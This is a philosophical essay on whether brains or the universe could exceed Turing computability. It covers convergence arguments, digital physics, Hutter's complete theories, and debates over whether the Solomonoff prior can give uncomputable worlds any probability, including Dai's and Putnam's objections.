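Another argument starts from the agreement among the definitions of calculability that Church, Gödel, Turing and others proposed in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Gödel's remark in 1946 that Turing's notion of computability was important because it did not depend on the formalism chosen. Proposals to go further do not agree in this way:

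| Proposal | What it would compute if it worked |
|---|---|
| Accelerating machine | Whether any given program halts |
| Analog network with limited (polynomial) time | Some uncomputable problems, but not all |
| Analog network with exponential time | Every yes-or-no problem about finite strings |
| Machine that calculates with exact real numbers | Every yes-or-no problem about whole numbers |
| Brain as Penrose describes it | Something that no particular oracle machine matches |

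On this argument, the Turing level is a natural boundary, while each proposal beyond it reflects whatever its inventor put in.

Copeland replies that the agreement concerns only what a person can calculate by mechanically following rules, so it is not evidence about what other machines can do.

The argument is stronger when it includes machines that nobody designed to imitate a clerk. Computers made of colliding billiard balls or quantum circuits also can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't. The same is true of the differential analyser, the continuous machine that Turing used as an example in 1950. The mathematician Claude Shannon described an idealised version in 1941, and Marian Pour-El proved in 1974 that a Turing machine can always approximate what it does. The analyser can't even compute every Turing-computable function. Copeland objects that Pour-El's proof unfairly assumes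 that very small changes to the analyser's settings make no difference to its output, whereas a Turing machine may distinguish two inputs that differ only in the billionth digit. This is a fair point about idealised machines, but it is less persuasive about real ones, since every instrument has limited precision.

Very different definitions also converge on the same class of functions above the Turing level. The machines that Putnam and Gold analysed may change an answer any finite number of times, without ever signalling that it is final. In 1959 the logician Joseph Shoenfield had already proved that such machines compute exactly the functions that a machine with a halting oracle computes. So the Turing level is not the only natural class of functions, and we can't infer from agreement among definitions which class occurs in nature.

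### Where would one stop?

The arithmetical hierarchy suggests a different argument. It has no highest level, so anyone who claims that brains exceed Turing machines must choose among infinitely many levels, and any choice seems arbitrary. Someone who claims that brains are Turing-equivalent avoids this choice.

The Turing level is not the lowest level of computational power, though critics treat it as the lowest when they ask what makes it special. Finite automata are weaker than Turing machines, and so are machines that must finish within a time limit fixed by the length of the input. If parsimony simply meant choosing the weakest machine, we should describe the brain as a finite automaton.

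Proponents reply that evidence rules out the levels below Turing computability for an idealised person, who can carry out any program given enough paper and time. No comparable evidence requires a higher level, so the Turing level is the lowest one that fits what people are known to do.

This reply is good, but it depends mostly on the evidence. An arbitrary-looking choice is not a reason to reject a theory that the evidence supports. Physicists accept that space has three dimensions, though it might have had four or forty, because they can count them. Similarly, if experiments pointed to a halting oracle in the brain, the fact that stronger oracles are conceivable would not be an objection. But existing theories such as Orch OR don't specify which function the brain computes, so there is no particular level of hypercomputation to look for.

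### A universe made of computation

In *Rechnender Raum* ("Calculating Space", 1969), the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed that the whole universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow a simple rule like those in the Game of Life. Particles would be patterns moving across the grid. He called these patterns "digital particles". The American computer scientist Edward Fredkin later developed a similar view, called digital physics, in which every region of space and time contains a finite amount of information.

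The appeal is easy to see in the Game of Life, where four short rules produce structures that move, grow and reproduce. Some very large patterns work as universal Turing machines, and can run the Game of Life inside itself. If the fundamental laws of physics were like these rules, they would be extremely simple, and the universe would be Turing-equivalent.

Copeland and colleagues argue that a defender of Zuse's proposal must show that one underlying computation could produce all known physics, find experimental evidence that the computation exists, and explain what hardware runs it. They concentrate on the hardware. A laptop's computations run on silicon chips, and the original version of the Game of Life used plastic counters on a board. The hardware cannot be one of the patterns that the computation produces, because it has to exist for the computation to happen. If everything in physics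 is a pattern in the computation, the hardware must be something outside physics.

Copeland and colleagues consider several answers to the question of what runs the universe's computation. One could assume some unknown kind of stuff, but assuming it only to solve this problem is contrary to parsimony. The physicist Max Tegmark uses abstract mathematical objects, which many philosophers already accept. In the version they describe, our universe is the output of an abstract universal Turing machine with random input. They object that a computation is a series of changes, while mathematical objects exist outside time and never change. Treating the computation as a convenient fiction for making predictions doesn't solve the problem, and neither does admitting that nobody will ever know what runs it.

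These objections apply to the claim that the universe *is* a computer. But a Turing-equivalent universe needs no hardware, because a program could match its behaviour even if the universe, like a stomach, computes nothing. A person can therefore believe that the universe is computable and still reject digital physics as extravagant.

### Every computable universe at once

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber took program length as the measure of simplicity and reached a surprising result. A program that generates our universe might be short, but a program that generates every computable universe is probably shorter still. It needs only these instructions:

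1. Run the first program for one step.
2. Run each of the first two programs for one more step.
3. Run each of the first three programs for one more step, and continue in the same way.

Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. If our universe is computable, its program is in the list, so this procedure generates our universe along with all the others. The procedure is itself a tiny program, but using it to explain our universe means accepting that a vast number of other universes exist too.

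Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, shows why such a theory explains less than it seems to. Write the whole numbers in binary one after another:

1 10 11 100 101 110 111 1000 …

The resulting string contains every finite pattern of 0s and 1s. If a very long string of bits could describe the entire history of our universe, that description appears somewhere in the output. A program of one or two lines therefore produces a perfect description of our universe. Hutter calls this a theory of nothing, and nobody can predict anything from it without knowing where to look. The position of a particular million-bit pattern itself takes about a million bits to write down.

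Hutter's remedy is to count the observer's location as part of the theory. A complete theory has one program that generates the universe and another that picks out what a particular observer in it experiences, and the best theory has the shortest combined length. This also explains why it was reasonable to accept that the Earth is not the centre of everything. A theory with the Sun at the centre has to specify which of eight planets we live on, which takes three bits that an Earth-centred theory doesn't need. Picking out one star among a hundred billion takes 37 bits, one galaxy among a hundred billion takes another 37, and one person among eight billion takes 33. The total is about 110 bits, or 14 typed characters. Modern astronomy saves far more than that by replacing a separate set of circles for each planet with a few general laws.

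By the same measure, Schmidhuber's collection of universes offers almost no gain in simplicity. To make predictions with it, we would have to specify which universe is ours, and the obvious way is to give its program. Hutter concludes that finding our place in the collection is as hard as finding an ordinary theory of our universe.

None of this is an argument that our universe is computable. Hutter assumes it is when comparing these theories, and a ranking by program length leaves out uncomputable universes because they have no programs. The Solomonoff prior, which turns program lengths into probabilities, has the same limitation.

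### Short laws without short programs

A law can be short even when it is hard to put on a computer. The wave equation takes one line and, in suitable units, contains no arbitrary numbers. A rule that replaced it with a grid of cubic cells would also have to specify the size of the cells, the length of each time step and the directions of the grid's edges. The grid would also make a wave's speed depend on its direction. With the simplest such rule and very short time steps, a wave ten cells long travels about 1.1 per cent faster along the diagonals of the cubes than along their edges. Physicists have found no sign of such a grid, though the difference shrinks as the cells get smaller, so a fine enough grid would escape notice.

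Tegmark has also proposed a "computable universe hypothesis", that the mathematical structure of our universe is defined by computable functions. He acknowledged that almost every successful theory in physics violates it by using continuous quantities. Simplicity of laws therefore counts against digital physics, but it does not support hypercomputation, because a program can approximate the solutions of the known continuous laws to any desired accuracy, given sensible measures of error.

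The verdict of parsimony depends on both the hypothesis and the measure:

| Hypothesis | Laws | Ontology | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain follows known neural mechanisms | The same as for other matter | Nothing new | Exists |
| The brain also contains a halting oracle | One more law, possibly a short one | A new kind of physical process | None |
| The universe follows continuous, computable laws | Short | A continuum of possible states | Exists, for any chosen accuracy |
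| The universe is a grid of cells | Short, but the grid needs extra details | Finitely many states in each region, and perhaps hardware outside physics | Exists and is exact |
| Every computable universe exists | One short rule | Enormous | Very short, until one adds the observer's location |

For the brain, the Turing-equivalent hypothesis is simpler on all three measures, though its laws may be only slightly simpler. A law that includes the halting function can be short, because that function can be defined in one line.

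Copeland describes an imaginary machine that is almost as simple. It receives two electric charges, reverses the sign of one, adds them, and prints 1 if the total is exactly zero and 0 if it isn't. When the machine is used on a program *p*, one charge is zero, and the other is 2^−*s* units if *p* halts after *s* steps and zero if *p* never halts. The machine prints 1 exactly when *p* never halts. It has only a few instructions and no hidden list of answers, but it needs perfect precision. If the unit is one coulomb, any program that runs for more than 62 steps before halting needs a charge smaller than that of a single electron.

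A defender of hypercomputation can therefore ask why simplicity should mean having a short program. The choice between two ordinary programming languages makes little difference, because a fixed interpreter translates one into the other and the length of the shortest description changes by at most the interpreter's length. But suppose someone adds an instruction that determines whether a given program halts. A universe with a halting oracle has a short description in the new language, and no interpreter written in the old language can translate it. Anyone who measures simplicity by ordinary programs has therefore decided against the oracle before comparing any theories. The usual justification is that people can only calculate predictions from theories that have programs. This is a good reason to look for such theories first, but it does not show that nature is limited to what people can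 calculate.

Even so, a short definition gives the oracle only a small advantage over computable alternatives. An ordinary program needs only 40 extra bits to match an oracle's answers about the first trillion programs, using Ord's method of counting how many programs halt. This program might take too long to be useful, but running time does not count towards program length.

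## Should a rational reasoner give uncomputable worlds any probability?

A reasoner who learns by the rules of probability needs a prior, a starting probability for each hypothesis. When evidence arrives, Bayes's rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A hypothesis that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, whatever the evidence. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior based on computer programs. It assigns a probability above zero to each individual pattern that a program can generate, and zero to every other. A reasoner who used this prior could never come to believe that a brain, or anything else, solves the halting problem.

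### A weighted mixture of forecasters

Solomonoff treated learning as predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s that arrives one digit at a time. A forecaster is a rule that gives a probability for the next digit, based on the digits so far. Its probability for a whole string is the product of the probabilities it gave to each digit that occurred. For example, a forecaster that always gives the next digit a probability of 1/2 gives every three-digit string a probability of 1/8.

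One can combine many forecasters in a mixture. Each forecaster *i* receives a positive weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to at most one. If forecaster *i* gives the string *x* a probability of μᵢ(*x*), the mixture gives it

ξ(*x*) = *w*₁μ₁(*x*) + *w*₂μ₂(*x*) + *w*₃μ₃(*x*) + …

Suppose there are two forecasters, Coin and Ones, each with a weight of one half. Coin always gives the digit 1 a probability of one half, and Ones always gives it a probability of one. After the digits 111, Coin's term in the sum is 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16, while the term for Ones is still 1/2. Ones now has 8/9 of the total weight, so the mixture gives another 1 a probability of 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18. If the next digit is 0 instead, the weight of Ones falls to zero and stays there, and the mixture then predicts exactly as Coin does.

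A common score for forecasts is log loss. A forecaster that gave probability *p* to the digit that occurred loses −log₂ *p* bits. A probability of one half costs one bit, one quarter costs two, and a correct certainty costs nothing. The total loss on a string *x* is −log₂ μ(*x*). Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that a mixture never does much worse than any of its members:

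1. The sum for ξ(*x*) contains the term *w*ᵢμᵢ(*x*), and no other term is negative, so ξ(*x*) ≥ *w*ᵢμᵢ(*x*).
2. Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality: −log₂ ξ(*x*) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(*x*) − log₂ *w*ᵢ.

The mixture's regret, which is its total loss minus that of forecaster *i*, is therefore at most −log₂ *w*ᵢ bits. This bound holds for every string, because the proof does not depend on where the string came from.

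For example, suppose a sequence records which programs halt, with each digit written twice in a row. No program can generate this sequence, but a simple forecaster can give each new digit an even chance and then predict its repetition with certainty. Over the first million digits, this forecaster loses 500,000 bits. A mixture that gives it a weight of 2^−1000 loses at most 501,000 bits, whereas Coin loses a million. The mixture's loss never exceeds the forecaster's by more than 1,000 bits, so after a billion digits the difference averages at most a millionth of a bit per digit. The mixture can therefore use a computable regularity in an uncomputable world even though it contains no correct theory of that world.

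### The Solomonoff prior and Kolmogorov complexity

The Solomonoff prior is essentially a weighted mixture of all computable forecasters. A forecaster whose program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from summing to more than one. A program of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, gets a weight of 2^−1000.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* gives an equivalent definition. Feed coin flips to a universal machine as its program, and let *M*(*x*) be the probability that its output begins with *x*:

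*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^−ℓ(*p*), summed over the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

Each program counts only up to the bit at which *x* has appeared. Some programs print a few digits and then run forever without printing another, so the probabilities that the next digit is 0 and that it is 1 can add up to less than one. Around 1970, the mathematician Leonid Levin worked out a rigorous theory that allows for this.

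The shortest program for *x* contributes the largest term, so *M*(*x*) is roughly 2^−*K*, where *K* is the length of that program, called the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* binary digits but fewer than 2^(*n*−10) programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

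No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could examine strings in order until it found one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would have to be below a million bits too, which is a contradiction.

### A constant that lists the halting programs

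Suppose physicists could measure a constant of nature to thousands of binary digits, such as the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism and is now known to about 33. Someone notices that the *n*th digit seems to be 1 if program *n* halts and 0 if it doesn't, and every digit that anyone can check agrees. Many people would suspect a law of nature. A Solomonoff reasoner, with the Solomonoff prior and the unlimited computing power it requires, would always give that law a probability of zero, because no computable forecaster predicts all the digits.

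The closest computable rival is that the *n*th digit is 1 if program *n* halts within *K* steps, where *K* now stands for some enormous fixed number. A few words can describe some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a trillion, but *K* must be at least as large as the running time of every halting program whose digit the physicists have measured. The longest of these running times grows faster than any computable function. A program that printed such a *K* would also let us work out which of those programs halt, so for the first *N* programs it needs roughly log₂ *N* bits, plus a fixed number. About that many bits are also enough, because by Ord's method one can state how many of the programs halt and let *K* be the step at which the last of them does.

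| Digits measured | Approximate cost of describing *K* |
|---|---|
| A thousand | 10 bits |
| A million | 20 bits |
| A trillion | 40 bits |
| 10^30 | 100 bits |

The law's description doesn't contain *K*, so it never gets longer. If a reasoner gives the law a weight of 2^−150 and the rest of the rival's description takes 100 bits, the law becomes the better explanation after about 2^50 digits, or roughly a quadrillion. A different nonzero weight would change the number of digits, but with a weight of zero the law could never become the better explanation.

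The Solomonoff reasoner would reject the law completely and still predict the digits almost as well as someone who knew it. By these figures, the rival that fits the first trillion digits has a weight of 2^−140, so the reasoner loses at most 140 bits in total on those digits. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 140 times in the trillion.

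### Dai's aliens

The computer engineer Wei Dai made a similar objection to the prior in *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), which imagines aliens who sell black boxes that answer one halting question an hour. Scientists find no fault with a free sample, and many people are ready to believe the aliens. But the AI in charge of protecting Earth from fraud uses the Solomonoff prior, so it concludes that a halting oracle is impossible and that the box has been right by chance.

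"Pure chance" is an exaggeration, because the AI would prefer a computable explanation, such as a limit of *K* steps, and could keep predicting correct answers. But Dai is right that it would never accept the aliens' explanation, no matter how long the box kept succeeding.

A prior based on machines with a halting oracle would cover this box, but it would give zero probability to a box that solved the halting problem for those machines. Dai had earlier proposed using descriptions in the language of set theory, which can define objects at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy and far beyond, but this doesn't solve the problem either. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a later post by Dai, bases the general argument on Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. A device that recognised all the truths of the chosen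 language would have no description in that language, so the prior would give it zero probability.

Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, adds an argument that works against any single prior:

1. Let *P* be any probability distribution over the whole numbers.
2. Let *x* be the smallest number to which *P* gives a probability below 2^−1,000,000. (Dai used a far smaller threshold.)
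3. Step 2 describes *x* in a few words, so *x* is simple and deserves a much higher probability. (This step is disputed.)
4. *P* therefore does not give every simple object the probability it deserves.

A commenter on Dai's later post objected that a description should count only if someone can use it to compute *x*. Dai replied that some unknown uncomputable physics might allow a device to find *x* and show it to us. With this reply, the argument depends on such physics being possible. If we grant that it is, no definable prior can cover every describable world.

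The AI researcher Ben Goertzel answered the 2005 version by saying that these paradoxes never arise in the experience of any finite system.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, gave a more precise answer in the 2009 discussion. He argued that the Solomonoff prior is "trying to beat any computable probability distribution" that someone might use to predict the universe, which doesn't require assuming that the universe itself is computable. He pointed out that a person who reasons about halting oracles may still be reasoning by a computable process. If so, the mixture already includes that person's forecasts, and by the regret bound a Solomonoff reasoner can do only finitely worse.

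Dai agreed that a computable person couldn't beat the prior at forecasting, but doubted that this was enough for making decisions. Suppose a being with a hypercomputer works out which digit a Solomonoff reasoner considers more likely and always supplies the other one. The reasoner then guesses wrong every time, while someone who always guesses 0 is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky replied that the reasoner's log loss would still be almost as good as Coin's. By the regret bound, the reasoner's probabilities must approach one half, so it would make its wrong guesses with less and less confidence.

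Dai then described a game without an adversary. The sequence consists of runs of 1s separated by single 0s, and the lengths of the runs are busy beaver values. A bet on 1 always pays 2^−100, and a bet on 0 pays 1 if the digit is 0. A person who knows how the sequence works should always bet on 1, because the runs are so long. According to Dai, a Solomonoff reasoner will keep betting on 0 at easily described points, such as when a run reaches exactly twice the length of the previous one. Each wrong bet forfeits only 2^−100, but the reasoner never stops making them, so its total loss grows without limit.

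The loss grows so slowly that it takes more than 10^30 wrong bets to lose a single unit. The person also has the advantage of knowing the rule. But Dai is right that a limit on log loss doesn't imply a limit on losses in every betting game. Yudkowsky's reply therefore holds for forecasts scored by log loss, but only against computable opponents.

### A sheet of digits

Chaitin's constant seems to provide a harder test. Usually written Ω, it is the probability that a universal machine halts when coin flips supply its program:

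Ω = Σ 2^−ℓ(*p*), summed over the programs *p* that halt.

If the only programs that halted were 0 and 110, for example, Ω would be 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.101 in binary. The actual value depends on the choice of universal machine.

The first *n* digits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to *n* bits halt. One could run all programs in parallel and, whenever a program of ℓ bits halted, add 2^−ℓ to a total. Once the total reached the number given by those *n* digits, no other program of *n* bits or fewer could halt, because it would add at least 2^−*n* and push the total above Ω. A plain list of which programs halt would need about 2^*n* digits to hold the same information. The digits of Ω are almost incompressible, since no program much shorter than *n* bits can print the first *n* of them. On these digits alone, a Solomonoff reasoner does about as badly as Coin.

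Now suppose the aliens sell a sheet of paper with what they say are the first thousand digits of Ω. In 2002 Cristian Calude, Michael Dinneen and Chi-Kou Shu calculated the first 64 digits for one machine, so people could check a few. As the checks succeed, people become more confident in the rest of the sheet. A Solomonoff reasoner could do the same, even though the digits of Ω pass every test for randomness that a program can run.

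But the reasoner has seen the sheet too. One computable forecaster copies its predictions from the sheet, so it expects each newly verified digit to match. If this copier's program is 20 bits longer than Coin's, the two are equally probable after 20 successful checks, and the copier is about a thousand times more probable after 30. So the reasoner comes to expect further matches, as people do.

Trusting the sheet still differs from relying on the Solomonoff prior, because it means believing that all the digits are correct, including those nobody will ever verify. If everything ZFC proves about programs is true, it can establish only finitely many digits of Ω, and the same holds for any stronger system that people might write down. The Solomonoff prior only forecasts observations, so it doesn't directly settle whether an unverifiable digit is correct. Similarly, it can predict what a person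 will probably say next without settling whether that person's brain contains a halting oracle.

### Is it enough that our minds are computable?

In online discussions, some defenders of the prior argue that it matters only whether our minds hypercompute, not whether the world does. If our minds don't, they say, we can use only computable models, so we lose nothing by leaving out the rest. A critic objected that computable models might still fail, and that we could then conclude that the world isn't computable even if we had no better model.

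We can reasonably assume that our own minds are computable when we ask whether a physical constant or an alien box is uncomputable. But that assumption is circular when the question is whether brains exceed Turing computability, because it presupposes that ours don't.

We can avoid circularity by making the argument conditional. If a person's brain is Turing-equivalent, they can't beat a Solomonoff reasoner's log loss by more than a fixed number of bits. This regret bound doesn't cover a person with a halting oracle in their brain, who could predict every digit of Ω correctly while the Solomonoff reasoner lost about one bit per digit.

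Defenders can also reply that we could treat the hypercomputing part of a mind as part of its environment. The rest of the person would then be a computable reasoner who receives messages from an oracle, and a Solomonoff reasoner who received the same messages would do almost as well. This preserves the regret bound, but only by granting that something in the person's head may be uncomputable. The bound compares forecasters that receive the same information, so we can't use it to determine where that information comes from.

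The bound shows how strong the evidence would have to be. If a person's total log loss were lower than the Solomonoff reasoner's by more than *B* bits, no forecaster with a program of *B* bits or fewer could have done as well as the person. Ruling out every program of up to 10^15 bits, Turing's upper estimate for the brain, would require a difference of more than 10^15 bits.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

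Hilary Putnam had shown in 1963 why no real reasoner can have the guarantee that Yudkowsky described. Putnam was criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal measure of how strongly evidence supports a prediction. As Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains, Putnam thought that an adequate method should eventually recognise every computable pattern and should itself be computable. No method can do both:

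1. Suppose that a computable forecaster eventually recognises every computable pattern.
2. Build a sequence by calculating the forecaster's probabilities for the next digit and choosing whichever digit it considers less likely. If the two are equally likely, choose 0.
3. The forecaster is computable, so the sequence is too.
4. The forecaster never gives the next digit a probability above one half, so it never recognises the pattern.

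Laplace's rule, for example, gives the next digit a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being 1 if *k* of the *n* digits so far have been 1s. This probability starts at one half, so the first digit of the sequence is 0. The probability of a 1 then falls to 1/3, so the second digit is 1. That returns the probability to one half, so the third digit is 0. The sequence continues 010101…, a pattern a child would soon recognise, but the rule's predictions never reflect it. A more sophisticated forecaster would predict this sequence correctly, but some other computable sequence would defeat it.

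Carnap replied that some patterns don't matter. Putnam's example was a law that made the objects in prime-numbered positions red, and Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. Excluding such patterns avoids the contradiction, but the method is then no longer universal.

Putnam believed that scientific practice could meet both conditions. Scientists propose hypotheses over time and use the earliest one that still fits the data, so they will eventually settle on the true hypothesis if someone proposes it. Sterkenburg argues that this leaves scientists in the same position as Carnap's method. If a program could produce all their proposals and carry out their tests, Putnam's proof would apply to them, and there would be some computable pattern they would never recognise. People who eventually recognised every computable pattern would exceed Turing computability, but nobody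 has shown that people can do this. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem also relied on an ability that nobody has shown people to have.

Solomonoff and Levin partly avoid Putnam's argument by asking for less than full computability. No program can calculate *M*(*x*), but a program can approach it from below by finding more and more programs that print *x*. The mixture of everything that programs can approach from below can itself be approached from below, so no contradiction arises. But the forecast for the next digit is a ratio, such as *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), where *x*1 is *x* followed by a 1. As the estimates of both numbers rise, their ratio can rise or fall. Sterkenburg proves that no program can approach these forecasts from below. A program can only produce estimates that eventually settle down, and it can't indicate when they have.

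Putnam's argument also applies if we accept all forecasters of this kind as legitimate and look for the best among them. A machine with a halting oracle can calculate their forecasts, so for any one of them it can build a sequence on which that forecaster fails. Sterkenburg notes that the same problem arises at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Dai found the same difficulty with priors based on stronger machines.

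Anyone using the Solomonoff prior would have to stop calculating at some point and make a forecast. If a program could determine when to stop, the resulting forecaster would be computable, and it would fail to predict some computable pattern. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* adds that very powerful computable predictors are necessarily complex, so no simple program predicts nearly as well as the Solomonoff prior.

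Sterkenburg also describes a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth, who pointed out in 2023 that two defences of the prior don't work together. When critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, defenders reply that priors based on different machines almost certainly agree in the long run. When critics object that nobody can compute the prior, defenders reply that we can use computable approximations. But different approximations may disagree for ever. By Putnam's argument, each must fail on some computable sequence, and they need not fail on the same ones.

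### How much of this comes from simplicity?

The Solomonoff prior would still support a Turing-equivalent universe if its preference for computable worlds followed from parsimony (Occam's razor). *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) examines an argument that might seem to provide such support: Solomonoff's forecasters favour simple sequences and are provably reliable, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

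Sterkenburg's answer relies on the coin-flip and mixture definitions describing the same set of forecasters. Any mixture will eventually predict well if the true forecaster is one of its members, whatever positive weight that member has. So the proof of reliability assumes that the world follows some forecaster in the mixture, which amounts to assuming a form of computability, but it doesn't rely on simplicity.

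We can check this by changing the weights. Suppose someone gave the largest weights to programs exactly a million bits long and smaller positive weights to all the others. The regret bound would still hold, and the mixture would still learn every computable pattern, though it would take longer to learn the simple ones. Any set of weights must eventually favour shorter programs in a loose sense, because infinitely many weights can add up to one only if they shrink towards zero. But this fact about infinite sums gives no reason to think that short programs are more likely to describe nature.

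In the 2026 paper, Sterkenburg distinguishes two ways to interpret the Solomonoff prior. The first treats it as a way to find the truth, which requires assuming that a computable process generates the data. This assumption is a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis and is hard to evaluate. The second, which Yudkowsky proposed, treats it as a way to predict as well as any possible forecaster, which requires assuming that possible forecasters are computable. This is more plausible, but it excludes the Solomonoff reasoner, whose forecasts are uncomputable. Neither interpretation derives computability from simplicity, so we can't use the prior as evidence that the universe or the brain is Turing-equivalent.

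Sterkenburg also doubts that the prior is a useful ideal to approximate. With a suitable choice of universal machine, any computable method counts as an approximation to it, so the advice to approximate it rules nothing out.

### Making room for uncomputable laws

The regret bound itself shows that a reasoner can include uncomputable worlds with very little extra loss. Suppose a new mixture gives the Solomonoff prior a weight of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 among uncomputable laws, such as the one about the physical constant. On every sequence, its total loss exceeds the Solomonoff reasoner's by at most −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.015 bits. If one of the added laws is true, the new mixture can eventually favour it.

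Nobody could calculate such a law's forecasts in every case, but the Solomonoff prior is also uncomputable. A person can still check the law wherever the answer is known, as the physicists did with their digits. Dai adds that a reasoner may be able to prove that one choice has a higher expected payoff than another without being able to calculate either payoff. In the busy beaver game, for example, the person knows to bet on 1 without knowing how long the next run will be.

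This mixture would still leave out most uncomputable worlds, because there are uncountably many uncomputable functions and a prior can give positive probability to at most countably many separate hypotheses. The hypotheses that the mixture adds would have to be laws that someone can define, and by Dai's argument no definable list of them is complete. A reasoner can therefore give some probability to the brain containing a halting oracle, but must give zero probability to almost every other uncomputable function that a brain might compute.
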